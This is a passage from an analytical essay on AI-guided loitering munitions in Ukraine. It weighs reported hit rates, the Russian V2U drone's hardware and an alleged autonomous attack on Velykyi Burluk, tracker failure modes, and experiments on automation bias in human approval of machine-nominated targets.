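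Most Russian drones with an automatic lock are simpler than the Lancet. The Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood aircraft, follows a contrasting, moving object that the operator has marked, and it continues the attack if the link fails. CSIS stresses that the Molniya doesn't classify what it follows, so it can't use a label to detect that the lock has moved from a truck to something else. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets.

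### Hit rates with and without automatic guidance

Despite these errors, automatic guidance has spread quickly because drone pilots in Ukraine often can't see the target. Many of the small explosive drones there are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot flies by watching the drone's camera feed. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports that CSIS found, from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, that automatic terminal guidance raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

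Breaking Defense (2025) put the improvement at three or four times, which is at the low end of the same range: 3.5 times if the rate rises from 20% to 70%, and eight times if it rises from 10% to 80%.

Part of the gain comes from not needing a radio link, rather than from recognising targets better than a person can. The interviews don't compare the software with a pilot who has a clear picture and a steady link, as Zhao had. Manufacturers also have a product to sell, and pilots may save their guided drones for targets that are easy to hold. Between a fifth and a third of guided drones still miss, and the published figures don't separate those that the enemy shot down from those that lost the target or drifted to something else. The laboratory scores in Chinese papers can't fill this gap, because they are based on single pictures and don't measure whether the software stays with one vehicle.

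A test in 2026 came closer to measuring the guidance itself. Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state body that supports defence technology, had drones from seven companies attack a moving vehicle. According to RBC-Ukraine, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from more than 500 metres and hit the vehicle after the pilot let go of the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass, and six of the seven passed.

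If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a company passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| Chance of a hit on each attempt | Chance that a company passes | Expected passes among seven |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 70% | 78% | 5.5 |
| 80% | 90% | 6.3 |
| 90% | 97% | 6.8 |

Six passes are therefore about what one would expect if the drones hit 70 to 90% of the time, which agrees with the interviews. But even if every company's drone hit only half the time, at least six of the seven would pass in about 6% of such tests, so the result can't exclude much weaker drones.

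RBC-Ukraine mentions no other vehicles on the course and no jamming. If there were none, the test measured how well the drones kept their target but not whether they would have switched to a similar vehicle next to it. It is also unclear whether the pilot marked the vehicle. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* quotes the ministry saying that each drone had to "detect and acquire" the vehicle, which could describe the pilot and drone together or the software alone.

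The tenfold rise in Defense Daily's title has no published starting figure, but other reports also describe rapid growth. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports that automatic guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range winged drones in 2026. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 km, and its optical system can detect, track and engage targets.

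Longer ranges also give a lock more time to go wrong. The Decoder reports that automatic recognition in Ukraine now works at about one kilometre on average, up from 300 metres, and at two kilometres in good conditions. Suppose a munition locks on at these distances, flies at 100 km/h and has a 1% chance each second of drifting to another object. The chance of a wrong lock at impact would be about 10% from 300 metres, 30% from one kilometre and 51% from two. The 1% is invented, and real errors are not spread evenly over time. An early lock helps against jamming, but it also lengthens the part of the flight that nobody can correct.

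A good lock also doesn't improve the original choice of target. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* relays Reuters' account of a pilot who struck "what appeared to be" a Russian tank about 20 km away and said he could not have reached it without automatic guidance. If the target was something else, the software would have guided the drone to it just as precisely.

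### The V2U and its Chinese board

Ukraine's military intelligence service says that Russia has gone further with the V2U, a loitering munition that its forces began using in combat in early 2025. According to the service, the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

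Reports that Russia's V2U drone carries a Chinese-made computer are partly right. Four sources name the Chinese company Leetop as the maker, but Hubina and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* give the model as A203, while CSIS and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) give it as A603. All four agree that the processing module, which does the heavy computing, comes from the American company Nvidia, so only the board around it is Chinese. The reports depend largely on the same Ukrainian examinations of captured drones, so they don't confirm one another independently.

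A commercial board is weak evidence of Chinese involvement in the targeting software. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones of all types and found that China supplied less than 9% of them, while American companies supplied more than half.

The claim about target selection is harder to check. In May 2025 seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has examined captured V2Us, said the drones apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and attacked. According to Long War Journal, if the targets were civilian and the drones identified them by themselves, the software may have confused civilian with military targets, or its makers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as military because soldiers on both sides use them.

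CSIS describes the same incident with fewer reservations, as a case of independent target selection. But it also reports that V2Us Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, and Long War Journal writes that an operator could fly the drone by hand over such a connection. A person could therefore have chosen the targets in May. The evidence for independent target selection is stronger for V2Us recovered in October and November 2025, which had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have steered them in flight. Even these drones could have been flying to a point that someone had entered, rather than choosing their own targets.

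CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone. Its earlier study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that AI mostly helped with separate tasks such as tracking and the last stretch of flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise described drones that generally still needed an operator to identify the target. The two CSIS studies are compatible because the earlier one mainly describes Ukraine's drones and the later one Russia's.

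### Which failures a person can notice

The KVD002, the Lancet and the V2U illustrate three failures that a hit rate doesn't distinguish.

| Failure | Reported case | What an operator with a picture would see | If the link is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the target | The KVD002 and the boat | No lock, or one that keeps breaking | The software may detect the loss, but nobody can help it |
| Keeping the wrong target | The Lancet and the debris | A steady lock on a different object | The weapon hits the wrong object |
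| Choosing a wrong target at the start | The V2U at Velykyi Burluk, if the reports are right | A steady lock on an object that should never have been a target | The weapon attacks as designed |

Losing the target is the easiest failure to notice, because the software can warn the operator, who can usually also see that the lock has broken. It may also be the least dangerous failure for civilians, if the weapon then breaks off its attack.

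To notice a drifting lock, the operator must compare the picture with his memory of the object he chose. A shift from a tank to rubble is easy to see, but a shift from one grey van to another is hard to spot. If the lock slips in the last two seconds before impact, he may see the mistake too late to stop the weapon.

When the initial target is wrong, an operator can catch the mistake only from what the picture shows, such as a market stall or a bus. An operator who chose the target himself already believes it is right, and a perfect lock gives him no reason to look again. The War Zone points out that human operators also make terrible errors and may be less reliable than the software.

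Designers can reduce either of the first two failures by allowing more of the other. A tracker that accepts only a very close match will often lose its target, while one that accepts a loose match will stay locked on, but sometimes to the wrong object. With a working link, the strict setting is better because a person can find the target again, as Zhao did. Without a link, each lost target is a wasted munition, so an army has a reason to choose the loose setting even though nobody can then correct a lock that drifts.

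The software can also search for the target again after losing it. Ukrainian experts interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describe drones that do this after losing contact with the operator. One warned that a system error on a long flight without an operator could make a drone act against its purpose and endanger friendly troops or civilians. If the software mistakes a similar truck for the one it lost, the munition strikes a truck nobody chose, and its flight record may show only that the target was lost and found again.

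## Whether a person who approves a machine's choice can correct it

The operator of the KVD002 could tell that the computer had lost his boat because he already knew which boat he wanted. An operator who approves a target the machine nominates lacks that knowledge, and he can protect the people near a wrongly nominated vehicle only if he notices the mistake.

### Three views of the approval step

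Arms makers tend to argue that better recognition strengthens human control. BAE Systems, whose Swedish arm made the munition in Scaleout's test, writes that AI has made weapons better at detecting targets and telling them apart, and that armies with outdated systems may hit a civilian aircraft or a city street. On this view, when an officer orders an attack on tanks, software that mistakes fewer buses for tanks carries out his intention more faithfully. The argument doesn't depend on commercial interest. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, also lists a better ability to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets among the possible benefits, but he insists that only experiments can show whether it materialises.

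Bode and Watts take nearly the opposite view. They argue that decades of adding sensor-based targeting to weapons have already reduced the judgement people exercise over specific attacks, and have set precedents for "acceptable" control that nobody openly examined. Longer range and flight time also make it harder to predict where, when and against whom a loitering munition will use force. An operator may still have the formal power to refuse an attack but know too little to use it. Bode and Watts want states to preserve real-time human assessment of each targeting decision as a "firewall", and to ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions, however accurate it becomes.

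The psychological part of this vigilance view is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that automation bias is strongest under the conditions that make autonomy militarily necessary, such as high speed and broken communications.

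A third group asks whether the weapon can strike something other than what the person chose. According to BAE Systems, the Pentagon has long used a version of this test to class self-guiding weapons as semi-autonomous or not autonomous. In Task & Purpose, an American military news site, retired US Air Force general David Deptula draws a related distinction between AI that supports the steps from finding a target to striking it and AI that controls them. For this group, the operator's alertness matters less than what the weapon can do after the operator has decided.

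The accuracy and vigilance views disagree about a fact, namely what people do when a machine gives them a recommendation.

### Deciding first, then seeing the machine's answer

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including city dwellers in China. Participants each saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the recommendations right or wrong at random and gave none in some rounds.

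People who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those who knew a little, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Participants who had got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. These figures measure how readily people follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. The main results pool the nine countries, so they don't show whether the Chinese participants behaved differently.

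In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken it earlier. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer against a guide, a cadet had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for a civilian. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to them.

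That is encouraging for armies that train their operators, but the 8.3% excludes cases where a cadet had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and kept his answer, so it is not the share of machine errors that the cadets missed. The cadets also had their own first answers to defend, which a munition operator lacks if he sees a labelled box before he has formed an opinion.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that unjustified distrust is far more common than unjustified trust. The 45% figure is probably inflated, because it seems to count cadets who were already right, received correct advice and kept their answers as having rejected the advice. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, about four-ninths of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials. The paper counts 516, so it almost certainly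 included trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports far more trust in a harsher experiment, a simulated drone war with 135 participants. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, some marked as enemies and some as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall whether it had been an enemy or a civilian. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

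When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than guessing. The researchers stress that they were not modelling real target identification. Participants also had no way to check the robot's opinion, because the mark was no longer visible. Those who changed their answer had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it.

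The two results probably differ more because of what the participants could verify than because some were soldiers and others civilians. A munition's operator may face both situations during one flight. While the vehicle fills only a few pixels, he has little to check the label against, much like Holbrook's participants. When it fills the screen, he can compare it with what he knows about tanks, as the cadets compared wings with their guide. He therefore depends most on the software when he approves a target early.

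### When the machine's answer is already on the screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a setup closer to a weapon's display. In 2024, Australian officer cadets watched film clips through a simulated gun sight and decided whether to shoot. In half the clips, an actor emerged from a cabin in uniform or civilian clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had a text label like those that recognition software produces, and the label was sometimes wrong.

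The labels had no statistically significant effect. The 54 cadets in the first round made the right decision 77.6% of the time. The 27 in a second round, who saw darker and blurrier clips, did so 69.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that both the fears and the hopes about such labels may be premature, at least in simple situations where people trust their own eyes.

The second round was too small to support many other conclusions. For a figure in uniform with a rifle in the blurred clips, the researchers' model gives a 70% chance of a correct decision without a label, 90% with a correct label and 87% with an incorrect one. An effect this large would matter a great deal if real, but it may be chance, because incorrect labels should not help people almost as much as correct ones.

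Serving soldiers have also approved recommendations from a copy of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* put online in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky describes what is evidently the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The researchers found no automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when many civilians were at risk. This difference disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target.

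The study of Israeli soldiers is the strongest evidence against the vigilance view, because its participants were soldiers and their task was approval. But approving fewer strikes does not mean correcting the machine better. Suppose 20 of 100 nominations are wrong and a distrustful operator rejects a quarter of them at random. He stops 5 wrong strikes and 20 correct ones. Of the 75 that go ahead, 15 are wrong, which is still 20%. There are fewer wrong strikes only because there are fewer strikes. To lower the share, he must reject wrong nominations at a higher rate than correct ones, and the published summaries don't show whether the Israeli participants did.

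The explanations that closed the gap raise the same difficulty, because they may have helped people recognise good nominations or merely made every nomination look better justified. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that automation bias fell most when people had to check the machine's output themselves, and that simplistic or demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

People may also behave differently in an experiment than in a war. A reader raised this on the blog Schneier on Security, in *AI for Military Support* (2026), quoting the paper's reference to reports from Gaza that operators approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli system that searches for suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders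 had accepted. If they are right, the decisive choice was a threshold set beforehand, which tests of individual operators would miss.

An operator can also judge only what the system shows him. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, contrasts two commanders. One sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the machine's top choice. The other sees a single "best" target after the system has filtered out the rest, so he can reject it but can't discover that the evidence fitted another vehicle better. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes a similar point about ranked target lists with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm, where the system frames the decision before a person formally makes it. The aircraft experiments could not detect this problem, because their participants always saw the whole picture first.

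### A small Chinese experiment

*Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications with a task much like an approval screen. Aircraft, weapons and other targets moved across a map, at most ten at a time, and an alert appeared when the software judged one suspicious. The participant accepted or rejected the alert with "yes" or "no". Each person handled 30 tasks at each of four reliability levels, from 50% to 90%, and knew the level in advance.

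The researchers wanted to tell from eye movements whether an operator trusts the software too much or too little. Only 10 participants produced usable data, and the experiment measured trust, not how many wrong alerts people caught. The method could let a control station detect when an operator has stopped looking. That would help most on a long watch, when the operator has come to accept the software's choices out of habit.

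A munition's crew would rarely know in advance how reliable its target recognition is. Real targets are scarcer in some places than in others, so the crew could not tell from a manufacturer's figure how often to expect a mistake over a particular town.

### Fewer wrong strikes and less correction

The accuracy and vigilance views can both be right about the same weapon. In the table, the operator never rejects a correct nomination, which overstates his accuracy but keeps the arithmetic simple.

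| Software and operator | Wrong nominations per 100 | Share of them he stops | Strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer software, alert operator | 20 | 50% | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| Better software, trusting operator | 5 | 10% | 99.5 | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| Better software, alert operator | 5 | 50% | 97.5 | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| Better software in unfamiliar surroundings, trusting operator | 20 | 10% | 98 | 18 | 18% |

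Between the first two rows, wrong strikes fall from 11% to 4.5%, as the accuracy view predicts. But the number of wrong strikes the operator prevents falls from ten to 0.5. The better software would be wrong 5% of the time without him, so he now makes almost no difference to the result. An army that looks only at its error rate would see an improvement and have no reason to ask whether he was still checking.

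The third row shows the effect of the operator's lost attention, and the last row shows when it becomes serious. If the same software is used in a place where it makes four times as many mistakes and the operator trusts it as much as before, 18% of strikes are wrong, more than with the poorer software and the alert operator. He may not learn that the software is making more mistakes until somebody inspects the wreckage.

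The fall from 50% to 10% is an assumption, but evidence supports its direction. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The size of the drop for trained munition operators is unknown, but the cadets' low rate of switching to wrong advice suggests that training could make it smaller.

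Past accidents have involved both relying too much on automated systems and wrongly overriding them. In 2003, errors in the American Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

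Because of accident records like these, some engineers ask whether the person improves the result at all. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. When the system was right more than 90.5% of the time, people did better with it than alone, but never as well as the system by itself. They overturned some of its correct decisions and let some of its errors stand.

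That result transfers poorly to weapons, because both kinds of mistake count equally in a face-matching score, and missing a tank is not as bad as striking a bus. An operator who rejected ten correct target nominations for every wrong one he stopped would make the operator and software together less accurate than the software alone, but could still be worth having.

The percentages also don't show how many strikes there are. Shereshevsky worries most about scale, and compares a traditional process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. At the rates in the first two rows, the traditional process's 100 nominations a year would lead to 10 wrong strikes, and the AI system's 18,250 would lead to about 820. There would be 82 times as many wrong strikes, even though the software would be a quarter as likely as the traditional process to nominate the wrong object.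 He adds that even if every strike were lawful, strikes on this scale would remove a form of restraint, since armies have never been obliged to attack every lawful target, and often could not.

An army could try to keep operators alert by making them mark the target before the software shows its box, the same order as in the aircraft experiments. The operator would then pick the target and use the software as a second opinion. This would not work at one approval every three seconds, the pace a mass attack by Atlas could require. In the aircraft test, people had 7 or 10 seconds for a first answer, and Holbrook's participants had no time limit.

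### The comparison with fire-and-forget missiles

Defenders of autonomous munitions reply that armies long ago accepted weapons that people can't correct after launch. BAE Systems writes that "fire and forget" has been evolving for more than 70 years, and that the final approach takes only seconds, which is too little time for people to make and send decisions. A gunner who fires such a missile can't call it back if a child runs into the road. By this argument, a munition that loses its link after an operator has approved a tank as its target is no worse than that missile.

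An operator who approves a particular target and cannot then call off the munition can fairly be compared to a gunner who has fired. Both saw the object, judged it and gave up the ability to reverse the decision. The operator may even be better placed, because the munition can send back pictures for most of its flight, while the gunner has only what he saw at launch.

The comparison fails when the weapon finds its target after the person has finished deciding. The gunner cannot correct his missile during its flight, but it is heading for an object he has seen. A munition that searches for half an hour cannot be corrected while it chooses a target, and vehicles that nobody considered may drive into its area. BAE Systems blurs this difference. Its definition of autonomous engagement refers to targets that operators have chosen, yet its examples include LOCAAS, an American project for a small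 munition that was to search an area and find vehicles by itself. BAE Systems also praises weapons that share targets and jointly choose which to attack first. A person could select a group of targets for such weapons without ever seeing its members.

The chosen-target view handles this better than the other two because it depends on the weapon's behaviour rather than the operator's state of mind. But if it were applied literally, every self-guiding missile would fail, since any lock can drift, as the Lancet's did to a pile of debris. In a workable version, the test would be whether the designers gave the weapon a way to go on to another object when it loses the first one or judges it destroyed. The damage-assessment software from NUDT would let a weapon do that without a radio link, and so would a tracker that searches again and accepts a similar truck.

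Engineers could test for this without studying operators' psychology. An operator would approve one of two similar trucks, and the engineers would then cut the link, hide the approved truck behind a wall and see whether the munition attacks the other. A manufacturer could publish the result as easily as it publishes range and warhead weight, but the test would not show whether the operator was right to approve the first truck.
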